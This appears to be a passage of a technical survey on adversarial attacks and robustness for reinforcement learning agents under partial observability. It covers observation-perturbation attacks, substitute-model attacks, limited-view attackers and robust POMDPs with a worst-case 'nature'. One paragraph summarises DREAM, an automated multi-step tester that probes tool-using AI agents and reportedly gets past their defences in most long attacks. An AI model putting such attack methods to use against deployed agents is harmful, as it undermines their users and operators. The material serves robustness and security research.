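The larger budgets in these tests should be interpreted with some caution. In Lunar Lander, the budgets range from 0 to 1, but with noise of 0.05, an $\ell_1$ budget of 0.2 already allows up to 95% of the probability to move from good episodes to bad ones. Above this budget, the certificate depends almost entirely on the worst possible return. This may partly explain why risk-averse training helps most at large budgets.

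### Proved bounds beside measured attacks

| Certificate | Does it cover victims with memory? | May the attacker use the true state and history? | How does it compare with measured attacks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy smoothing | Yes | Yes | Far below the measured scores |
| *CROP*, tree search | No | Yes | Equal over a wide range of attack sizes |
| Safety search | Only with the extension to windows | Yes | No attack scores reported |
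| Risk-sensitive return | Not in the paper's model | The paper assumes an attack on the first observation only | No attack scores reported |

The worst case is known exactly when the tree search's bound equals the score under attack, which happened mainly in Freeway. In Pong, the search could certify a return above zero only for small perturbations and little noise.

The gap between certified and measured robustness is harder to interpret for policy smoothing. Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents and found them much more robust than the certificate guaranteed, but couldn't tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak. Their attack chose perturbations that worked on average over 128 samples of noise. The victim acts on a single sample, so a perturbation that works on average can still fail when the attacker uses it.

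## Attackers that see only part of the environment

Researchers still usually assume that the attacker sees the true state. In *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, the attacker sees the state of a whole team of agents, even though it can alter only some agents' observations. A real intruder who had taken over two robots' sensors would probably see only what those two robots see.

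### The attacker's own POMDP

Schott and colleagues describe the attacker's problem as a POMDP in which the victim is part of the environment's transition function. Their attacker sees the true state. If it sees only the sensors' output instead, each step goes as follows:

1. The sensors produce an observation $o$ of the true state $s$.
2. The attacker intercepts $o$ and sends $\tilde o$ instead.
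3. The victim, in memory state $m$, takes action $a$ and updates its memory.
4. The environment moves to $s'$, and the sensors produce $o'$.

The attacker now has to infer both $s$ and $m$. If it sees the victim's action, Bayes' rule gives its new belief:

$$b'(s',m')\propto O(o'\mid s')\sum_{s,m} b(s,m)\,\pi(a\mid m,\tilde o)\,p(s'\mid s,a)\,\mathbf 1[m'=f(m,\tilde o,a)]$$

The victim's action is evidence about its memory, and the next sensor reading is evidence about the environment. If the attacker can't see the action, it must sum the right-hand side over all possible actions.

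An attacker that has the victim's weights and has controlled its observations from the start can often recompute $m$, which leaves only $s$ to infer. A black-box attacker doesn't know $\pi$ or $f$, so it has to learn a model of the victim before it can calculate this belief. The limit on perturbations also has to be defined by distance from $o$, since an attacker that can't see $s$ can't check whether $\tilde o$ is in $B(s)$.

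An attacker may do almost as much damage without seeing the state. In the tiger problem, the victim normally earns about 4 per door. An attacker that sees the tiger can report the wrong side every time, so the victim opens the tiger's door after two readings and loses 102. An attacker that sees only the genuine readings can reverse each one. The victim then opens the tiger's door whenever the genuine readings would have led it to the safe one, which happens 97% of the time, so it loses about 99 per door on average. Even an attacker that sees nothing and always sends "left" makes the victim lose an average of 47 per door.

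Reversing the readings works so well because the attacker has the same evidence the victim would have used. The attack would work less well if the harm depended on something the sensors don't report.

*Baiting AI* (2026), which studies attacks on industrial systems protected by AI, also models its attacker as a POMDP agent. However, it defines the attacker's policy as a function of the current observation alone, so the attacker can't use its history to infer the hidden part of the state.

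### Eavesdropping and substitute models

A black-box attacker can learn about the victim by watching it. Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers that can intercept and alter the frames of an Atari game but can't play the game themselves. Some could also overhear the victim's actions or rewards. Each attacker trains a substitute model on whatever it can collect:

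| What the attacker collects | What the substitute learns to predict |
|---|---|
| Frames only | The next frame |
| Frames and rewards | The victim's future rewards |
| Frames and actions | The victim's action |

The attacker then computes the small perturbation to each frame that most increases the substitute's error and sends the altered frame to the victim. The attack relies on transferability, which means that perturbations that cause errors in one network tend to cause errors in others trained for related tasks.

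Inkawhich and colleagues tested the attacks on DQN and PPO victims in four games and compared them with a stronger attacker that could train its own agent in the game. The substitute that predicted actions did about as much damage as this attacker in every game. The one that predicted rewards generally needed larger perturbations, and the one that predicted frames was usually the weakest. But in Breakout, predicting frames worked roughly as well as the best methods. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest this is because nothing in Breakout happens at random, so a model that predicts the next frame also has to learn what the victim will do.

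The victims had all been trained with random noise, because ordinary Atari agents fail under almost any noise. The damage therefore shows that the perturbations themselves transferred.

An attacker that can observe both actions and rewards can also choose when to attack. It predicts the next frame for each possible action, estimates the future reward from each, and attacks only when the estimates differ widely. This worked much better than attacking at random moments, but not as well as using an agent trained in the game.

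These attackers knew less about the victim than about the environment. They saw the same four stacked frames that the victim acted on, and those frames show nearly everything that matters in these games.

### Attacking without reading the observations

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took away more of the attacker's information. Their victims are teams of agents that have to cooperate, and in most of the 22 tasks each agent sees only its surroundings. They compared four kinds of attacker with the same limit on perturbations:

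| Attack | What the attacker uses | What the perturbation does |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The victims' networks and observations | Makes each victim's best action less likely |
| Imitation | Observations and actions | Does the same to an imitation of the victims |
| Misalign | Observations only | Makes the agents' observations disagree |
| Hadamard | No observations at all | Pushes the agents' observations in perpendicular directions |

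Misalign trains a network to predict each agent's observation from the others' observations, then looks for perturbations that make the predictions as wrong as possible. This is meant to stop agents from coordinating by making them see the same target in different places. The Hadamard attack is meant to create the same disagreement with a fixed pattern. If two agents each see a target's coordinates, it might add $(\epsilon,\epsilon)$ to one agent's observation and $(\epsilon,-\epsilon)$ to the other's.

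In six of ten food-gathering tasks, at least one of the two new attacks, Misalign and Hadamard, matched or beat the imitation attack. In two of six StarCraft battles, Misalign came close to the white-box attack. When the food-gathering agents could see only nearby squares, Hadamard did at least as well as Misalign, probably because the agents' views overlapped too little for Misalign's network to learn from. In several StarCraft battles, however, Hadamard was hardly better than random noise.

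An attacker can do serious damage with very little information. But the comparison doesn't show that extra information is of little use, because the four attackers also use different methods. The white-box attack targets only the current action, and an attacker with the same information might do much more damage by planning ahead.

Andam and colleagues also compared networks for Misalign. Recurrent networks generally worked best, and their lead was especially large in a warehouse task where robots see only a small area around them. This is some evidence that attackers with a limited view benefit from memory.

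### Training with the state, attacking without it

A simulator can provide the true state while the attacker is learning, even if the attacker won't have it later. The usual way to exploit this is an asymmetric actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, which chooses the perturbation from the attacker's own history $h_t$. The critic is a second network that estimates how well the attack is going, and it also receives the hidden information. The training update is

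$$\nabla_\phi J\approx\sum_t\nabla_\phi\log\nu_\phi(\tilde o_t\mid h_t)\,A(h_t,s_t,m_t,\tilde o_t)$$

where $\phi$ stands for the actor's weights and $A$ is the critic's estimate of how much better $\tilde o_t$ was than the attacker's average choice. The deployed attacker needs only the actor, so it never has to see $s_t$ or $m_t$.

The critic needs the history as well as the true state. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2021) shows that a critic given only the true state is generally ill-defined or biases the learning, because the policy's future choices depend on its history. In the example with two sensors, an attacker that has already worked out which sensor the victim copies can expect to do more damage than one that hasn't, even if the true state is the same.

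However, the critic doesn't need the full state. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (Ebi, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) proves that the gradient estimates stay unbiased when the critic uses any extra signal that depends on the state. In the paper's experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state. For an attacker, the victim's memory state might be a more useful signal than most of the environment's variables.

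The extra information doesn't always make learning easy. *Provable Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Privileged Information* (2024) proves, under standard hardness assumptions, that the basic method can need more than a polynomial number of samples, even in POMDPs with informative observations.

None of these three papers trains an attacker, but their results should apply to one, since an attacker facing a fixed victim is an ordinary agent in a POMDP.

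*Rethinking Robustness Assessment* (2024) also trains its attacker in simulation, but gives the attacker's policy only the victim's observations. The victim controls a four-legged robot using its current body-sensor readings, and the attacker pushes the robot's body. Four standard tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made the robot fall every time. After more training against these pushes, the robot was still vulnerable to a new attacker that could push in a direction the first couldn't. Neither attacker had a memory or saw anything the robot didn't.

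### Opponents with a limited view

*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) studies attackers that are opponents in a game. The attacker controls one team, and the victim is the other team, which follows a fixed policy. The attacker can harm the victim only through its own moves, not by tampering with the victim's observations. The paper assumes that the victim sees the whole state and the attacker sees only part of it, which reverses the usual arrangement.

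The attacker's view can be limited in three ways. Under an uncertainty limit, obstacles or faulty sensors hide opponents at random. A distance limit hides opponents that are too far away, and a region limit hides whatever is inside a certain area, such as a forest.

*SUB-PLAY* divides the attacker's problem into subgames according to how many opponents it can see. Against three opponents there are four subgames, for seeing none, one, two or three of them, and the attacker learns a separate policy for each. Some subgames rarely occur. If each opponent is hidden 25% of the time, all three are hidden at once only 1.6% of the time, so the policy for seeing none gets little training data. The method therefore shares recorded experience between subgames, especially similar ones and those with little data. It also keeps the best-performing version of each policy.

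In the main test, the attacker controls prey that try to avoid slower predators. The predators caught prey that moved in random directions about 90% of the time. With two prey, three predators and a 25% chance of hiding each predator, the catch rate was 78% under an attack without subgames. Dividing the problem into subgames weakened the attack, raising the catch rate to 83%. Sharing experience brought the rate down to 62%, and keeping the best policies brought it to 58%.

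On average across the settings tested, the attacks reduced the victims' performance to 52% of normal under uncertainty limits, 56% under distance limits and 59% under region limits. Five rounds of retraining the victims against the attacks didn't make them safe. Choosing from several victim policies helped in some settings, but only if the attacker hadn't practised against all of them.

*SUB-PLAY* also comes closest to directly comparing attackers with different views of the same victim. The table gives the predators' catch rates for two learning algorithms, so a lower rate means a stronger attack.

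| Chance that each predator is hidden | DDPG | MADDPG |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 49% | 63% |
| 25% | 40% | 58% |
| 50% | 48% | 58% |
| 75% | 50% | 59% |
| 100% | 54% | 64% |

Prey that never saw a predator did almost as well as prey that saw all of them, but with MADDPG, predators collided with them 4.5 times per episode instead of 3.3. The prey had learned to rush to the edge of the map and stay there. They are faster than the predators, so this works even when they can't see them. A limited view would probably do much more harm to an attack that depends on the victim's exact position.

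The attackers did slightly better with a partial view than with a full one. This can't be true of the best possible attacks, since an attacker with a full view could ignore part of it. Ma and colleagues suggest that hiding some information makes learning easier. Chance may also explain some of the difference, because each rate comes from 1,000 test episodes and has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, which doesn't include random variation between training runs.

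The prey choose a policy based on how many predators they currently see. A predator that has just gone behind an obstacle therefore counts as unseen, even though the attacker could have remembered roughly where it was.

### Keeping a record of the hidden system

Memory plays a bigger role in Lu, Gu and colleagues (2025), *DREAM*, a system for testing the security of AI agents that use software tools. The tester is itself an automated program that looks for weaknesses over several steps. Lu and colleagues model its task as a POMDP whose true state includes hidden files, the agent's internal logic and its security settings. The tester can't see these directly, so it keeps a belief $b_t$ and updates it after each action and response:

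$$b_{t+1}=\tau(b_t,a_t,o_{t+1})$$

This has the same form as a Bayesian update, but the working system doesn't calculate probabilities. Its belief is a structured record of facts, and the update $\tau$ adds whatever the tester has just learned. The tester can then use what it learned from one tool when it tests another. One weakness is that a false clue may stay in the record, whereas a probability could fall as evidence against the clue accumulated.

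Lu and colleagues tested 12 AI agents and found that more than 68% of the longer attacks got past the defences. They also found that attacks with five steps across five environments exposed weaknesses 4.8 times as severe as the static tests. These results don't show how much the belief itself helped, since the longer attacks also had more chances to act.

### Is it enough to prepare for an all-seeing attacker?

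In principle, an attacker that sees the whole environment can do at least as much damage as one that sees only part of it, provided both are limited to the same changes. This is a strong reason to use the all-seeing attacker when a guarantee is needed, since it avoids having to predict what a real attacker will see.

Training against an attacker that sees the true state doesn't by itself protect a victim from attackers that see less. One HalfCheetah victim trained this way lost almost half its reward under random perturbations. The all-seeing attacker used in training may also have been too limited in other ways, such as the size of its perturbations. Tekgul and colleagues precomputed perturbations that ignore the current state. Agents trained to keep their actions stable were less able to resist these once the perturbations reached 0.05, and in Pong the agents failed completely. An attacker's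 limited view doesn't protect a victim from perturbations larger than those it trained for.

The main argument for preparing for weaker attackers is that a victim prepared for the worst case may give up a lot of reward to stop an attacker it never faces. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, argue that real attackers first have to get past protected sensors, which limits how often and how strongly they can attack. They also point out that the best attack is hard to learn.

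Suppose the victim in the two-sensor example can also decline to guess and take a guaranteed reward of 0.4 at each step. Against an attacker that sees both the true state and the victim's memory, guessing earns nothing, so the victim should always decline, for a total reward of 4 over the 10 steps. The table compares always declining with always guessing.

| Actual attacker | Always guess | Always decline |
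|---|---:|---:|
| None | 10 | 4 |
| Sees nothing | 7.5 | 4 |
| Sees the true state | 5 | 4 |
| Sees the true state and past actions | 0.5 | 4 |
| Sees the true state and the memory | 0 | 4 |

Declining lowers the victim's reward by 6 if there is no attacker, but raises it by 3.5 if the attacker can watch the victim's actions. The right choice depends on which attackers are likely, and a defender may easily misjudge that.

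Measurements on real tasks don't settle the question. SA-PPO roughly halved HalfCheetah's ordinary score, but we can't tell from that how much of the loss a victim could avoid by preparing for an attacker with a limited view. A direct test, which none of these studies runs, would train one victim against an all-seeing attacker and another against an attacker with a limited view, then test both against each attacker under the same limits on perturbations. The best defence against an attacker with a limited view would be harder to compute, because it brings back the problem of beliefs about beliefs.

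Liu and colleagues avoid choosing one attacker in advance. Their method is Protected, the defence that keeps a collection of policies. During training, it looks for policies that no mixture of the others can match against every attacker. Once deployed, the victim draws a policy at random for each episode and gives more weight to those that have earned high rewards. With $K$ policies and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, each with a reward between 0 and 1, its average loss compared with the best single policy in the collection is at most

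$$2H\sqrt{\frac{K\log K}{T}}$$

The bound doesn't depend on what the attackers see, although Liu and colleagues define their attackers as seeing the true state. It shrinks slowly as the number of episodes grows. With five policies, the loss could still be 20% of the maximum return after 800 episodes, and lowering the bound to 5% would take about 13,000.

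## When the uncertain part is the environment itself

Even a victim prepared for many attackers usually trains as if its model of the environment were correct. But a drone may have a bent propeller blade, or meet stronger winds than its simulator produced. The probabilities it learned are then wrong, even though its sensor readings are genuine. Researchers prepare agents for this by letting an adversary choose the probabilities. They call this adversary nature because it usually represents ignorance about the world rather than an enemy.

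### A worst case over beliefs

Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, gives nature a set of options for every state and action. Let $p(s',o\mid s,a)$ be the probability of moving to state $s'$ and receiving observation $o$ after action $a$ in state $s$. In a robust POMDP, the agent knows only that these probabilities lie in an uncertainty set $P^a$. The best worst-case return from belief $b$ satisfies

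$$V(b)=\max_a\min_{p\in P^a}\sum_s b(s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s',o}p(s',o\mid s,a)\,V(b_{a,o})\Big]$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is again the updated belief. Nature's choice affects both what happens next and what the agent should conclude from it.

Suppose that in the tiger problem, listening is right between 75% and 85% of the time. The worst case is always 75%, because a less accurate sensor lowers the reward the agent can expect. At 75%, hearing the tiger two more times on one side than on the other gives a belief of 0.90 that it is there, compared with 0.97 at 85%. An agent that opens a door at this point loses about 4 per door, including the penalty for listening, while one that waits for a lead of four earns about 0.9. If the sensor is actually 85% accurate, the more cautious agent needs about 5.7 readings per door instead of 2.7.

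Osogami proves that $V$ is a convex function of the belief if the uncertainty set is convex. An algorithm can therefore approximate $V$ from below with a finite list of strategies, as the solver for one-sided games does. The agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so it updates its belief with the worst-case ones from the equation. The resulting belief is correct only if nature chooses those probabilities.

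The method took 24 seconds to find a robust policy for Heaven and Hell, a standard test problem in which the agent has to find out which of two places is safe. Planning over beliefs becomes too slow when there are many states.

### What nature sees and when it commits

The equation assumes that nature chooses after seeing the agent's action and can choose again at every step. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) shows that changing either assumption can change a model's value.

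In their simplest example, action A earns 300 with probability $p$, and action B earns 300 with probability $1-p$. Nature can set $p$ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9. If it moves second, it picks 0.1 against A and 0.9 against B, so the agent gets 30 on average whatever it does. If nature moves first, the agent can flip a coin and get

$$\tfrac12\times300p+\tfrac12\times300(1-p)=150$$

for every $p$. Nothing is hidden in this example except the other side's current move. The order matters because one number controls both actions. If each action had its own success probability, nature would set both to 0.1 and the value would be 30 in either order.

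Bovy and colleagues use the term stickiness for how long nature's choices last. A bent blade has full stickiness, because the drift it causes is unknown but constant. Wind has zero stickiness, because it can change at every step. Partial stickiness covers cases in between, such as a city that tries several positions for its drone detectors before fixing them in place.

Their example of why stickiness matters does involve hidden states. Reduced to its payoffs, it works as follows. The agent sees one of two equally likely signals and then answers A or B. The reward depends on a hidden state, X or Y:

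| | State X | State Y |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 200 with probability $p$ | 100 with probability $1-q$ |
| Answer B | 100 with probability $1-p$ | 200 with probability $q$ |

The state is X with probability 0.9 after the first signal and always Y after the second. Nature chooses $p$ and $q$ between 0.1 and 0.9 before the agent answers.

Suppose first that nature can choose again after seeing the signal. After the second signal, it sets $q=1/3$, so both answers earn 66⅔ on average. Any other $q$ would let one of the answers earn more. After the first signal, its best choice is $q=0.1$ and $p\approx0.31$, which makes both answers earn 64⅓. The value of the game is the average of these two payoffs, 65½.

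If nature has to commit before the signal, it must use the same $q$ in both cases. Keeping $q=0.1$ would let the agent answer A after the second signal and earn 90. Nature's best choice is now $p=q=1/3$, and the value rises to 66⅔.

The difference is small, but it can't arise in a robust MDP where nature chooses separately for each state and action. The agent needs no memory there, so it can act the same way every time it is in Y, and nature has no reason to change $q$. In the example, the agent's answer in Y depends on the signal it received, so nature gains by adjusting $q$ accordingly. An observation attacker gains from tracking the victim's memory for the same reason.

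A larger version of the example has a value of 74.0 if nature commits to its choices at the start, 71.9 if each choice becomes fixed once it might have had an effect, and 70.8 if no choice is ever fixed. In some of the robust POMDP methods that Bovy and colleagues classify, nature moves second and never commits, while in the rest it moves first and commits permanently. Results from the two groups are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same model. One earlier paper described its problem as a single unknown model, but its algorithm lets nature choose again at every step.

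*Robust Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Rasouli and Saghafian, 2018) had already connected these problems to zero-sum games in which the players receive imperfect private signals. Bovy and colleagues fully translate the problems into games, and allow nature to see only part of the environment too. They prove that a Nash equilibrium exists when the game has a fixed length, but the question is open for discounted games that never end.

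### Training memory against the worst model

To handle more states, Galesloot, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Iterative Planning for Robust POMDPs*, combine a recurrent network with a finite-state controller. The network is good at learning what to remember, while a computer can calculate the controller's worst case exactly. Their algorithm, RFSCNet, repeats four steps:

1. It picks one POMDP from the uncertainty set, computes an approximate policy for it, and records how that policy acts in simulated episodes.
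2. It trains the recurrent network to imitate those actions, then groups similar hidden vectors together. Each group becomes one memory state of a controller.
3. It calculates the controller's worst-case cost over the whole uncertainty set.
4. It uses a linear program to find a POMDP that is especially bad for this controller, and returns to step 1 with that model.

Step 3 works with pairs of true state and memory state, like the attacker's problem against a victim with memory. The probabilities may differ for each pair, so they can depend on what the agent remembers. This makes the calculated cost a safe upper limit. Step 4 needs an ordinary POMDP to train on, so it must choose one set of probabilities for each state and action, regardless of what the agent remembers. It weights all memory states equally, even those the agent is rarely in, so it may miss the worst model.

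The tests covered an aircraft collision-avoidance task and three grid worlds with moving opponents. In the aircraft task, for example, the pilot's probability of responding was known only to be between 0.6 and 0.8. The table gives worst-case costs, so lower is better. SCP is an earlier method that needs the number of memory states in advance.

| | Aircraft | Avoid | Evade | Intercept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
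| SCP, 3 memory states | 116.0 | 20.1 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| SCP, 9 memory states | 116.6 | 29.5 | 39.8 | 101.1 |
| RFSCNet, up to 9, median of 20 runs | 103.3 | 18.5 | 37.6 | 56.2 |
| Lower limit, if the agent saw the state | 94.2 | 18.1 | 31.2 | 17.0 |

RFSCNet's costs are the lowest in three tasks, and in Avoid it comes close to an agent that sees everything. SCP got worse with more memory. A controller with nine memory states can do anything that one with three can, so the larger search was evidently too hard for SCP. RFSCNet's weak result in Intercept may come from step 1, because Intercept requires the agent to gather information and the approximate policies that the network imitates are known to be poor at this.

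Searching for bad models helped more in some tasks than in others. In Aircraft and Intercept, RFSCNet beat versions that trained on one fixed model or on random ones. In Evade, ignoring the uncertainty worked about as well. In Avoid, always training on the highest allowed probabilities was slightly better, because these happened to be close to the worst case.

RFSCNet's guarantee holds even when nature can choose a new model at every step. It therefore also holds when nature fixes one model at the start, but it may be too cautious for that case. Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) study the fixed case in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*. Nature picks one model from a finite list before the run, and the agent is never told which.

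In their example, a robot crosses a small grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It can't see its own position, only whether there is an obstacle somewhere in its row. A policy trained for any one of the three grids hits the obstacle at least once on average in one of the others. A controller with just two memory states identifies which grid it is in and has at most about a 2% chance of a collision in any of them. Memory is useful here partly because nature's choice of grid stays fixed. If the obstacle could move at every step, remembering earlier observations would be far less useful.

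The algorithm, RFPG, finds the environment model on which the current controller performs worst and adjusts the controller to do better on it. This can make the controller worse on another model, so RFPG keeps the best controller it has found. It groups models that share parts of their structure instead of checking each one, which lets it handle more than 100,000 models. Its controllers outperformed those of competing methods on models left out of training.

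### A hidden condition fixed before the start

*Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) restricts the adversary further, to choosing a probability distribution $\rho$ over a hidden condition $z$, such as a fault in a machine. One condition is drawn from $\rho$ before the episode and stays fixed throughout.

The test case is Battleship, where $z$ is the layout of the ships and the agent fires at cells until it has sunk them all. (In Ahuja's terminology, the agent is the attacker and the adversary is the defender.) Let $L(\pi,z)$ be the expected number of shots that policy $\pi$ needs against layout $z$, and let the agent draw its policy from a distribution $\mu$. The expected number of shots is

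$$V(\mu,\rho)=\sum_{\pi,z}\mu(\pi)\,\rho(z)\,L(\pi,z)$$

and the minimax result is

$$\min_\mu\max_\rho V(\mu,\rho)=\max_\rho\min_\mu V(\mu,\rho).$$

The proof is short. A game of limited length with finitely many actions and observations has finitely many deterministic policies, even if they use the whole history. The game can therefore be written as a table with one row per policy and one column per extreme choice of $\rho$, so von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. For a real board, the table would be far too large to write out, so the theorem doesn't give a practical way to solve the game.

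Suppose a ship fills one cell and may be in either of two cells. An agent that always tries the left cell first needs two shots if the adversary puts the ship on the right. If both sides choose at random, the agent needs 1.5 shots on average, and neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The adversary needs to randomise here because an agent that knew where the ship was would need only one shot. Against a fixed agent, the adversary never needs to randomise.

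In the main experiment, Ahuja trained agents on different mixtures of layouts and tested them on uniformly random layouts and ones with the ships spread out. The table gives the average number of shots over three training runs. The robustness gap is the difference between the two tests.

| Training layouts | Uniform test | Spread-out test | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Uniform only | 90.0 | 100.3 | 10.3 |
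| Fixed mixture | 91.3 | 94.5 | 3.1 |
| Alternating uniform and spread-out | 93.3 | 84.4 | −8.9 |

Training on the fixed mixture reduced the gap from 10.3 to 3.1 shots but worsened performance on uniform layouts by 1.3 shots. The mixture was written in advance, so the improvement comes from more varied training, not from a learned adversary.

The figure of 100.3 can't be quite right, because the reported average for the worst tenth of those episodes is 100.0. Correcting it would barely change the gap. More importantly, a small gap doesn't imply good play. An agent that fired at random would have a gap of zero, since the layout wouldn't affect how many shots it needed on average. On the usual board of 100 cells with 17 ship cells, it would need about 95 shots, and the agent trained on the mixture needed almost as many when the ships were spread out. Ahuja acknowledges that simple scripted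 players do much better than the trained agents.

Ahuja also trained an adversary in alternation with the agent. In four of nine rounds, the adversary's layouts were easier for the current agent than uniform ones. More training might fix this. In one run, training the adversary four times as long changed its first layouts from 1.4 shots easier than uniform ones to 0.1 shots harder. But these differences are small for tests of 50 to 100 episodes. By Ahuja's conservative formula, a difference on a 100-cell board would have to reach about 36 shots to show with 95% confidence which layouts were harder.

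### How nature compares with an observation attacker

An observation attack can be written as a robust POMDP. The transition probabilities are known, and the uncertainty set for the observations in state $s$ contains every probability distribution over $B(s)$. If nature commits to its choice at the start, it becomes the fixed Markovian attacker of the SA-MDP. If it sees the history and can choose again at every step, it becomes an attacker with memory, like the one in Kaplowitz and colleagues' games.

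| Adversary | What it sees during the run | Does it use the agent's memory? | What it chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-MDP attacker | True state | No | Each observation |
| Nature in Osogami's equation | True state and latest action | Yes, through the belief | Probabilities at every step |
| Nature in RFSCNet's step 3 | True state and latest action | Yes | Probabilities at every step |
| Nature in a hidden-model POMDP | Nothing | No | One model, before the run |
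| Ahuja's adversary | Nothing | No | The distribution of the hidden condition, before the run |

The last two adversaries don't have to track the agent's memory, because they make their only choice before the agent has seen anything. They still need to know how the agent will use its memory, since that determines which model or layout is worst for it. An evaluator can find the worst one by running the agent in each candidate environment, without access to the agent's hidden vector.

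Adversaries that alter the environment have less control over timing than an observation attacker, but a victim can't always avoid their effects by ignoring its sensors. For example, a drone with a bent blade would still drift off course.
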